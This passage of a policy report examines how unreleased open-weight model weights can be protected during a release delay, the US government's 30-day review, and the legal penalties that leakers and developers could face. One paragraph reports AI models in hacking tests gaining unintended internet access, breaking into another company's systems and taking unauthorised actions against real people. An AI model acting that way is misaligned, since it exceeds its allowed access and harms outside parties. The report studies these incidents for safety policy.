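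A smaller model from the same family has the same problem, but its severity depends on what the tester wants to know. The 774-million-weight GPT-2 was a good guide to how credible readers would find the full version. Hacking ability may change less smoothly, and a security partner testing a smaller model could easily miss a jump like the one that surprised Z.ai in GLM-5.3.

### Limits on outgoing data

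Model weights take up far more space than the answers a model sends to its users, so a developer can cap the amount of data leaving the computers that store the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" of this kind. RAND expects the size of leading models to make theft easier to notice or prevent.

Such a limit only has to make the copying take longer than the delay. The table gives the average speed a thief would need, copying day and night, to finish each file within the delay.

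| Model | File size | 14-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu, most precise version | 45 GB | 0.30 megabits per second | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA, largest version | 130 GB | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 810 GB | 5.4 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Hypothetical very large model | 1.4 TB | 9.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

To protect the largest Llama 3.1 model for 30 days, a developer would have to keep unexplained outgoing traffic below 2.5 megabits per second, which is 1/400 of the capacity of a one-gigabit connection. That seems feasible. A thief could copy out Miqu in the same time at only 0.14 megabits per second, which is much easier to hide. A longer delay also requires a lower limit, because the thief has more time.

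The limit barely affects testers who use the model where it is hosted. It mainly slows the developer's own engineers when they move files between data centres. It can't stop a leak by an employee who copies the weights to a portable drive or by a partner who received the file legitimately.

Companies have had trouble keeping even their test systems sealed. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained unintended internet access during a hacking test and broken into another company's systems. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the access to a configuration mistake by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report on protecting weights. No weights leaked, but a test environment connected to the internet by mistake could also let a weight file out.

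The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave models internet access. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's tests, and that the institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. A testing agency that held unreleased weights would need both from the start.

### Vetting, logs and a second person's approval

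Some employees have to handle the weights, no matter how few outsiders get them. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access, so a malicious employee, or a thief with one stolen password, can't open the file alone. It also allows only approved software on staff computers. Investigators would need access logs after a leak, and the logs may also deter people who know about them.

These measures reduce research value only slightly, but they slow down daily work. They fail if two people cooperate to leak the weights, or if the second person approves requests without reading them. Even so, an upload system that required a second person's approval would probably have prevented the WizardLM-2 accident.

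Logs help only if the weights stay on computers where activity is logged. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some laboratories' weights are still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though the speaker expects developers to confine them to data centres. A log on a central server can't show what somebody does with weights on a laptop at home.

Vetting is the hardest of these measures to judge, because the public hears only about its failures. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the device was plugged in behind a television. The charge has not been proven and does not involve weights, but if it is true, OpenAI's vetting missed a spy.

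Anthropic says many of its controls are good practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations, so most of the evidence for them comes from other fields. In its longer account of the same measures, Anthropic admits its first version "will almost certainly not be perfect".

### RAND's scale and where the laboratories stand

Most discussions of how well a developer protects its weights use the five security levels from RAND's 2024 report. Each level describes the attackers that the developer's defences should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations.

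RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them current staff of leading AI companies, and compiled a list of ways to steal weights. They included a method if they found evidence of its use against any digital system, or if enough experts thought it realistic. Irregular, the co-author's firm, counts 38 methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The experts then estimated which attackers could carry out each one. RAND published rough averages of their answers, though most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The levels therefore rest on informed judgement, and nobody has measured how much each one reduces theft.

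RAND left published models out of its scope because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download has no value. A model awaiting release as open weights needs guarding only until its release date. For a short delay, level 3 is probably the most relevant, since it covers the insiders and criminals most likely to publish or sell the file. A government that stole the model two weeks before release would have it only two weeks early. That could still matter if defenders were racing to patch flaws, but the cost of level 5 would be hard to justify for such a short period.

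*Security* notes that no laboratory publicly states its security level, so any figure for a named company is an estimate. Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it activated the third, ASL-3, which has more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. That target resembles RAND's level 3, but choosing it does not show that Anthropic's defences reach that level.

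Protection against states is further off. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 safety policy, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. This is a reason to doubt that a private company could guarantee a defender-first window against a hostile government, however carefully it chose the defenders.

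No outside body has published a grade for any laboratory's weight security. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for outside auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the auditors are to check each company's controls, monitoring and detection systems, mostly to find out whether models are dangerous or break into other systems. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced milestones do not mention protecting weights, though an auditor could decide to examine that too.

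### The American review of up to 30 days

The United States has the only government scheme now in operation that delays model releases for testing. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability.

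The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The government helps choose these partners, who get access after officials do, and the order doesn't say how long they have the model before its public release. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Most of them would have neither the hardware nor the staff to run such a model and would presumably use a hosted one, which would avoid greatly increasing the number of organisations that hold weights.

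The government had considered a longer wait. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14 days. A shorter wait makes the weights easier to protect but leaves less time for tests.

The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk when the government gets access to models, but it leaves the details to the framework. White House staff went over the finished framework with companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so its contents are known only from press reports. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. Models under review would stay in high-security environments,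 with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employee access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, so more people would need monitoring. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

Axios does not make clear where the models would be stored or whose employees would face limits, and both details matter for leaks. Its phrase "would be stored" suggests that agencies would receive the weights, but it could also describe secure servers at the developer. Nolan thinks the employee limits seem to apply to the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework deals with leaks from inside the company as well as from the government.

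The scheme is voluntary on paper, and the order rules out using it as the basis for a licence to publish models. Some observers doubt that companies feel free to refuse. In Nolan's piece, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts a "de facto licensing regime". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the directive against Claude Fable 5 came only ten days after the order. A company that saw Anthropic shut off two models might well prefer to submit its next one.

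### What has changed since August

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and that companies did not have to disclose whether they took part or what the tests found. A coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Without participation figures or test results, nobody outside the process can tell whether the security rules have prevented a leak.

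The White House has narrowed the group that sees models first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying a Politico report, says the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American tests were finished. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Officials said they wanted to secure American systems first. If the institute works through hosted access, keeping it out does little to protect the weights, and the developer loses an experienced tester.

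American testing capacity looks small by comparison. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's testing centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has not said whether it stores developers' weights. If it does, it would have to pay for protecting them from the same budget as testing.

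The administration has not announced that it will extend its frontier model review to open-weight models. In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) described the August exemption as covering models made by US companies, which leaves the status of Chinese models less clear. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the open-weight developer Reflection AI had argued for an exemption at an earlier meeting. The Straits Times reported in *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* that a White House official restated the government's "strong support" for open-weight models on 24 November.

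That could change early in 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the president's Super Intelligence Force, which he set up on 4 October, has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around 1 February. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants a system for reporting incidents, possibly a mandatory one, and has warned that people can use open models for "nefarious" purposes. He has not said he wants to delay their release.

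The only working scheme so far provides little evidence about whether a government can enforce a waiting period for open weights. A company that submits a closed model plans to keep the weights private afterwards anyway, and its cloud partners already work under long-term contracts. The scheme doesn't test what happens in the weeks before a public download, when many firms need the file at once.

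### What an open-weight developer can use

An open-weight developer can give testers and security partners hosted access just as a closed one can, as Mistral did with its preview of Large 4. Hosted access is less useful to partners preparing for launch day, because they can't use a copy on somebody else's servers to check whether their own systems can run the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the firms that host open models.

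For much of this preparation, engineers need only a description of the design and a dummy file of random numbers. With these, they can make the program load the model, measure its memory use and tune its speed. They can't check whether the answers are right, because random numbers don't produce meaningful answers. A small trained model with the same design would let them catch many of the errors in the answers.

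Sharing the design is also risky. RAND warns that a model's architecture is so much smaller than its weights that an engineer can memorize it and take it out that way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to this kind of knowledge and notes that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A leaked design may help a competitor, but nobody can run the model with the design alone, so the leak doesn't end the delay.

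The remaining checks need the real file, but the developer can shorten the time partners have it. Suppose 30 partners receive the weights. At the invented rate of 0.02 leaks per partner per year, the chance of a leak is about 5% if they have the file for 30 days and 0.3% if they have it for two days. The true difference is probably smaller, because enthusiasts look hardest for leaks just before a launch, as they did with Llama 3.1.

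Encryption can protect the weights during transfer. Partners download an encrypted file days ahead, and the developer publishes the key at the release hour, as online shops do with new video games. If a hosting page became public too early, visitors would get a file they couldn't open. The key would then need protection, and limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop it from leaking because it is only a few dozen bytes long. Very few people should have the key before release, and no partner should be among them.

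Nobody can test an encrypted file, though. To let partners check the real weights, a developer can invite their engineers to run their software on its servers, or send the weights to locked hardware at the partners' sites. Both options take effort for every partner, and volunteers who maintain free programs may have neither suitable hardware nor a contract. A developer that refuses to give volunteers early copies may have to accept slow or faulty software on release day, like the program Meta supplied with LLaMA.

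## What could a person who leaks weights be punished for?

The threat of a lawsuit or prison term might deter people who could leak weights despite security measures. In the United States, five kinds of law might apply, though none was written specifically for model weights. The table gives the main requirements of each and the maximum penalty a first-time offender could face on a single count.

| Legal ground (US) | What the developer or prosecutor must prove | Maximum for an individual |
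|---|---|---|
| Contract or licence | The person agreed to terms, broke them and caused a loss | Damages, no prison |
| Trade secrets, civil | The weights had value because they were secret, the developer took reasonable steps to protect them, and the person obtained or disclosed them improperly | Up to three times the proven damages |
| Trade secrets, criminal | The same, and the person acted knowingly, meant someone other than the owner to gain economically, and knew the owner would suffer | 10 years, $250,000 |
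| Economic espionage | The person knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | 15 years, $5 million |
| Copyright, civil | The developer owns a valid copyright, and the person copied or distributed the work without permission | Actual losses and profits, or up to $150,000 per work |
| Copyright, criminal | Wilful infringement, either for gain or with copies worth over $1,000 in 180 days | 5 years |
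| Computer misuse | The person took information from a computer, or part of one, that they had no right to enter | 1 year, or 5 if they did it for gain or the information was worth over $5,000 |
| Export control | The person wilfully sent controlled weights abroad, or gave them to a foreign national, without a licence | 20 years, $1 million |

### Contracts and licences

Meta's approved researchers received LLaMA under a licence, so the obvious claim against one who leaked it is breach of contract. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that the terms AI companies attach to their models and the models' outputs are worth much. They found that companies had suspended accounts for breaches, but none had sued for damages or an injunction, even where they had easy cases. For instance, licences for Stable Diffusion almost always prohibit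 making fake nude pictures of real people, but many users have made them anyway.

The article attributes the problem more to the law than to the cost of lawyers. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so it loses much of its force if copyright doesn't protect the weights. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. And a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

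Henderson and Lemley were writing mainly about models and answers that companies already let outsiders use. A researcher's promise to keep an unreleased file secret is easier to enforce, because courts regularly enforce confidentiality agreements even when nobody holds a copyright in the information. The developer's own employees usually sign such agreements too. A customer's employee probably has no contract with the developer, so the developer would have to sue the customer, which might then dismiss the employee. A stranger who finds the file on a message board and posts it elsewhere has made no promise to anyone.

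Damages are also hard to calculate when the developer planned to give the model away, for example if a researcher publishes the weights two weeks early. A contract can fix a sum in advance, but American courts will not enforce a sum far above any plausible loss. English courts are somewhat more willing to enforce a high sum, since they also consider the developer's legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

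The weakness of contract terms matters for delay rules. Henderson and Lemley quote a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, that raised the idea of compulsory staged release with official approval of model licences. They warn policymakers not to rely on licence terms that no court has tested, and would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly.

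### Trade secrets, before and after the leak

Unreleased weights fit the definition of a trade secret well, because they are expensive to produce, competitors want them, and developers guard them. An open-weight developer has a weaker case than a closed one because it plans to release the weights, but a few weeks' head start still has commercial value. The developer also has to show that it took reasonable precautions to keep the weights secret. Someone accused of leaking LLaMA would surely argue that Meta didn't, because it sent them to thousands of people who had filled in a web form.

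An approved researcher, a customer's employee and a developer's employee could all be liable, since each got the file in confidence. The customer's employee could be liable even without a contract with the developer, as long as they knew, or should have known, that the file came with a duty of secrecy.

A criminal conviction is harder to get because the prosecutor must show that the leaker intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. This is easy to show when an engineer takes files to a rival, but the person who posted LLaMA on 4chan asked for no money and may have wanted only praise. A prosecutor could argue that everyone who downloaded the torrent got a valuable model for free, but a jury might not accept that this was the poster's purpose.

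American law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, so an employee who thinks a developer is hiding something illegal during a delay can take evidence to an official. The protection does not cover posting the weights publicly.

Once the file is public, it may no longer be a trade secret. For example, an industry body sued people who had reposted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs. In 2004 a California appeal court refused an injunction against one of them, Andrew Bunner, because the program had probably spread too widely to be a secret by the time the industry body asked for the injunction. The court accepted that a secret could survive a posting so obscure or brief that the people who could profit from it never notice.

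A leaked model that attracts thousands of downloads would hardly qualify as a trade secret. If a developer hides the page within minutes, as someone seems to have done with an early Llama 3.1 page, the weights might still be secret. The first leaker stays liable for destroying the secret, whatever happens afterwards. A stranger who reposts the file a week later has a much better defence, but someone who passes it on in the first hours, knowing where it came from, is taking a risk.

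The European Union's trade secrets directive of 2016 gives owners similar civil claims but leaves criminal penalties to member states. In Germany the maximum is three years in prison, or five in serious cases. Britain has the civil claims but no general offence of stealing a trade secret, so a prosecutor would need another charge, such as fraud by abuse of position.

### Why copyright is uncertain

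Copyright would be the most useful ground for a developer, because it binds even people who made the developer no promises, and publication doesn't end it. It also allows takedown notices. But American copyright requires a human author, and although engineers write the training program, pick the data and set the model's size, the program sets the weights.

In the leading ruling on human authorship, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a refusal in March 2025 to register copyright in an image. The applicant, computer scientist Stephen Thaler, had named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. The University of Pennsylvania Libraries' guide to the cases explains that the court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which makes sense only if authors are human. According to Garrett Ham's blog, the court also rejected the argument that Thaler owned the image as the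 machine's employer, because a work without a human author leaves nothing for an employer to own. The law firm Finnegan noted in March 2026 that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case.

A developer could argue that its case differs from Thaler's, because Thaler claimed no human author, whereas a company would name its engineers and point to the thousands of decisions they made. But these decisions shape what the model can do without determining any particular number in the file. The US Copyright Office took a similar line on AI-made works in January 2025, when it concluded that writing a prompt is not normally enough to make someone the author of the result. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* lists this guidance among the main official statements on the subject.

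A second objection would apply even if a court accepted the engineers as authors. Copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods, and Henderson and Lemley suggest that weights are purely functional in this sense, since they amount to instructions for turning an input into an output. No US court is known to have decided the point.

Several European rulings concern whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from, which is a different question from what a leaker could be punished for. In November 2025 the English High Court held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that Stable Diffusion's weights were not copies of the training pictures. ITLawCo, a consultancy, welcomed the ruling because it lets companies keep distributing weights as a product. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproducing them. *Can Model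 Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) discusses a preliminary Munich ruling of 31 July 2026 in the music rights society GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. If the Munich view prevails, a German who reposts leaked weights could owe songwriters money even if they owe the developer nothing.

British copyright law may give developers more protection. It covers some computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create them as the author. A developer would still have to show that weights are the kind of work this rule covers, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. EU law has no such rule and requires a work to reflect its author's own creative choices.

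The uncertainty over whether weights can be copyrighted also affects encryption. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking a digital lock only if the lock protects a copyrighted work, so a partner who cracked an encrypted model before its release date might not be violating the law. Copyright in the ordinary software that comes with a model is much more certain, since people wrote it. The LLaMA torrent included Meta's download program, for example, but a reposter could leave such files out.

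### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, suits a thief who breaks in from outside, like whoever took NovelAI's model, but not most leakers, because they had permission to open the file. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a licence plate for money in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, because he had not entered any part of the computer that was closed to him. The same reasoning would protect a researcher who downloaded LLaMA with a valid link and then passed it on, or an engineer who copied a model from a folder open to them.

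A developer can change this for its own staff by closing most folders to most people. An engineer who gets into a closed folder would then commit an offence before leaking anything.

Someone who only downloads a torrent or reposts it has not entered the developer's computer either. Shawn Presser's case is less clear, since he used a link that Meta had issued to someone else to download the files from Meta's server. A court might treat such a link like a borrowed password, or find that Meta had left the files open to anyone with the address.

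Britain's Computer Misuse Act sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for simple unauthorised access, and EU countries must set a maximum of at least two years for serious cases.

### Export control

For a short time, the United States seemed set to make sending advanced model weights abroad a serious crime. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion Rule, which added closed model weights to the list of goods and technology that need an export licence. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control covered models trained with 10^26 or more computer operations and required a licence for every destination.

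The BIS control did not cover models whose weights were already published, or closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. BIS did not think any existing model met the conditions yet.

The control never had any practical effect. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the official in charge, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply it. The press release and the instruction to staff didn't repeal the rule. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge the compliance risk for themselves, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office to decide whether the announcement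 counted as a rule.

The formal rescission took another 18 months. It came in a new rule restricting foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the end of the Diffusion Rule among the new rule's main provisions. The new rule presumably also removed the entry for weights.

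BIS can still restrict a single company's model by letter, as it did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting foreigners send prompts to a hosted model probably isn't an export, because users never see the weights, but that handing over the weights probably would be. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

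If BIS sent such a letter about an unreleased open-weight model, an employee who gave the file to a foreign colleague could face serious criminal charges. The prosecutor would have to show that the employee acted wilfully, which could be difficult because BIS sends these letters confidentially to the company and the employee may not know about the letter.

Published information falls outside the export rules if anyone may pass it on without restriction. Export control is therefore a poor tool for enforcing a waiting period, because an open-weight release takes the model outside the rules. A leaked file is harder to classify because everyone can get it, but the developer has not given permission to share it. A reposter would argue that the file was already published, while a prosecutor would argue that a thief can't lift the restriction on sharing it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls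 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only at the right chokepoints.

### The cases so far

Nobody is publicly known to have been criminally charged or sued for leaking a model's weights. The notices that Meta and Anlatan sent to GitHub led to no known court case.

The prosecution closest to a weight-leak case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models but, as far as the charges show, did not include a model's weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese technology company offered him a job as chief technology officer during this time, and that he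 founded his own company in China in 2023. He told potential backers that his company could copy and improve on Google's platform.

Ding's lawyers told the jury that he might have been a bad employee, which is not a crime, and that the documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes one lawyer saying that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented his crimes as theft for China's benefit.

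In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, and The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* gives the maximum sentence as ten years for each. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months.

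Even this was more than the federal sentencing guidelines suggested. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the guideline range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a systematic and brazen theft. Recommended sentences for theft rise steeply with the victim's loss, so this low range suggests that the court could attribute little measurable loss to Ding's theft. Ding must also pay Google about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of his fine differ. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives $25,000. Ding is appealing.

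Other engineers have received shorter and longer prison terms. Peter Kisang Kim, who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, got eight months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Chenguang Gong got 46 months on a single count. The Department of Justice says he transferred more than 3,600 files and that the stolen technology included sensors for detecting missile launches.

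All three men had taken commercial or military secrets, and none had published them online. Publishing a model early does more to destroy a secret than keeping a private copy, but if the developer was about to give the model away, it might lose almost no money. A court would be unlikely to punish such a leaker more harshly than Ding, unless the model was dangerous and the judge considered the risk to the public.

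A conviction also requires a defendant whom the authorities can identify and bring to court. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the Ding affair (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can hurt a foreign company that wants to use stolen weights in its business, but they do nothing to an anonymous person who posts weights on a message board.

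### A law against publishing too early

The US Congress has already made it a crime to put certain files online before their release date. The Family Entertainment and Copyright Act of 2005 makes it an offence to wilfully infringe copyright in a work being prepared for commercial distribution by making it available on a public computer network. The prosecutor must show that the person knew, or should have known, that the work was meant for commercial release. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five if the person did it for financial gain.

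This avoids two of the difficulties with trade secrets. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the owner lost money or that anyone else gained any, and a single upload is enough. It also does not matter whether the uploader had promised anything, so a stranger who reposts the file can be guilty too.

Gilberto Sanchez, a New Yorker, was convicted under this law for uploading an unfinished copy of the film *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* to a file-sharing site in spring 2009, about a month before it opened. He pleaded guilty, and in December 2011 a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to one year in prison, about as long as Ding's sentence. He said he had bought the copy from a street seller, which would make him a reposter and not the original source.

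The law covers computer programs as well as films and music, so a prosecutor could try to use it for model weights. The copyright problem would come up, and a defendant could also argue that weights are data and not a program. It is also unclear whether a free download under an open licence is "commercial distribution", though a company that earns money from hosting the same model could reasonably argue that it is.

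Even if weights qualified, the law would apply only to models awaiting a commercial release. It would cover the leak of Llama 3.1, a day before its launch, and perhaps that of Stable Diffusion, but not the leaks of LLaMA or miqu, whose developers were not preparing to put those weights on general release. That limit would not matter under a delay rule, which by definition concerns models with a release date. A legislature could also drop the copyright requirement and forbid anyone to knowingly publish a covered model's weights before the permitted date.

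Prosecutors of such an offence would still have to find the person responsible, and the courts would act long after the delay was over. Sanchez went to prison more than two and a half years after *Wolverine* opened in cinemas.

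## What penalty would a developer face for early publication?

Most laws that could punish a leaker protect the developer's property, so they don't penalize a developer that publishes its own model too soon. A delay rule has to bind developers too and allow for the different ways weights can get out early. The developer may publish them on purpose to win customers or attention. Its staff may publish them by accident, as Microsoft's researchers did with WizardLM-2. Someone who holds or has stolen the weights may also leak them while the developer is trying to keep them private.

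Early publication would not currently break a legal release date, because no country appears to have a general waiting period for open weights. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that US states were making rules in the absence of a comprehensive federal law. The voluntary federal review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The closest laws, in California, New York and the European Union, govern how developers secure their weights and what they must publish with a release. A developer who publishes early could be penalized for breaking those rules, but not for the timing.

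### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computer operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). None of the leaked models with a published training figure reached that level. Meta put the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

SB 53 requires a developer of such a model to publish a safety framework and comply with it if the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The company chooses the measures, and the state can enforce them. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller companies that train such models have some of the same duties, but the fine applies only to the large ones.

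SB 53 does little to penalize a developer that deliberately publishes a model early. The developer must post a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and, for large companies, a summary of the risk assessments, but it can post the report and the weights at the same time. Early publication would break the law only if the developer's own framework promised a wait. Even then, the developer has 30 days to publish a major change to its framework and the reasons for it. It could arguably shorten the wait, release the model and publish the change weeks later, though a court might decide that the published framework binds the developer until it posts a new one.

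An accidental release is easier to punish, because the developer would probably not have posted its transparency report yet. The text makes no exception for honest mistakes, but the fine depends on how serious the violation is. A developer can give weights to outside testers without publishing a report, because sharing them mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release.

After a leak, the developer's liability depends on whether it followed its own security practices. It must report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, and then within 15 days. It would not have to report a covered model leaking the way LLaMA did. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million.

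New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

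Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident. The law firm Alston & Bird, apparently describing the act before it was amended, lists unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights as reportable in itself, because it increases the risk of serious harm. The amendment aligned some key definitions with California's. If it also adopted California's definition of an incident, developers will have to report only leaks that hurt someone. In other respects, the act covers much the same cases as California's SB 53. Neither law penalises a careful developer for a leak it couldn't prevent.

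### The European Union

The EU's AI Act carries the highest fines now in force for this kind of conduct. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds this threshold, which is a tenth of the American one.

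Providers of these models have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A provider could therefore face a large fine if its model leaked from a badly protected server, but should face none if the leak happened despite good security.

A voluntary code of practice spells out these duties, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Signatories' security must address risks including unauthorised release and theft. They must protect a model until they publish or delete its weights, unless it is weaker than one that anyone can already download. If weights get out in a serious security breach, signatories must report it within five days, even if no one has been harmed. Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show in some other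 way that it complies with the Act.

Neither the Act nor the code sets a minimum wait before release. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by about the time of release, so a provider that finishes this work early can publish the same day. The Commission could fine a provider that skipped the work to publish sooner, or one whose staff carelessly uploaded the weights before the work was finished. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but withdrawing published weights only stops the provider's own distribution.

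### Proposals with heavier penalties

The harshest proposal came from Gladstone AI, a small American company, in a report that the US State Department commissioned and that became public in March 2024. The company urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison among the possible penalties. This would have been a ban rather than a delay, and it was aimed at developers that publish on purpose. The report included a notice that it did not represent the government's views. Congress has not adopted the recommendation, and the White House now says it supports open-weight models.

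OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law comes closer to a waiting period, because it would require a government evaluation before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluators could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The wait would therefore end on a fixed date, whatever they found. The blueprint also calls for developers to be liable for severe harms without blanket protection, but Khan notes that it doesn't define a severe risk or set a workable standard for liability. Days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse releases that fail a test. Reversal could work for a hosted model but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

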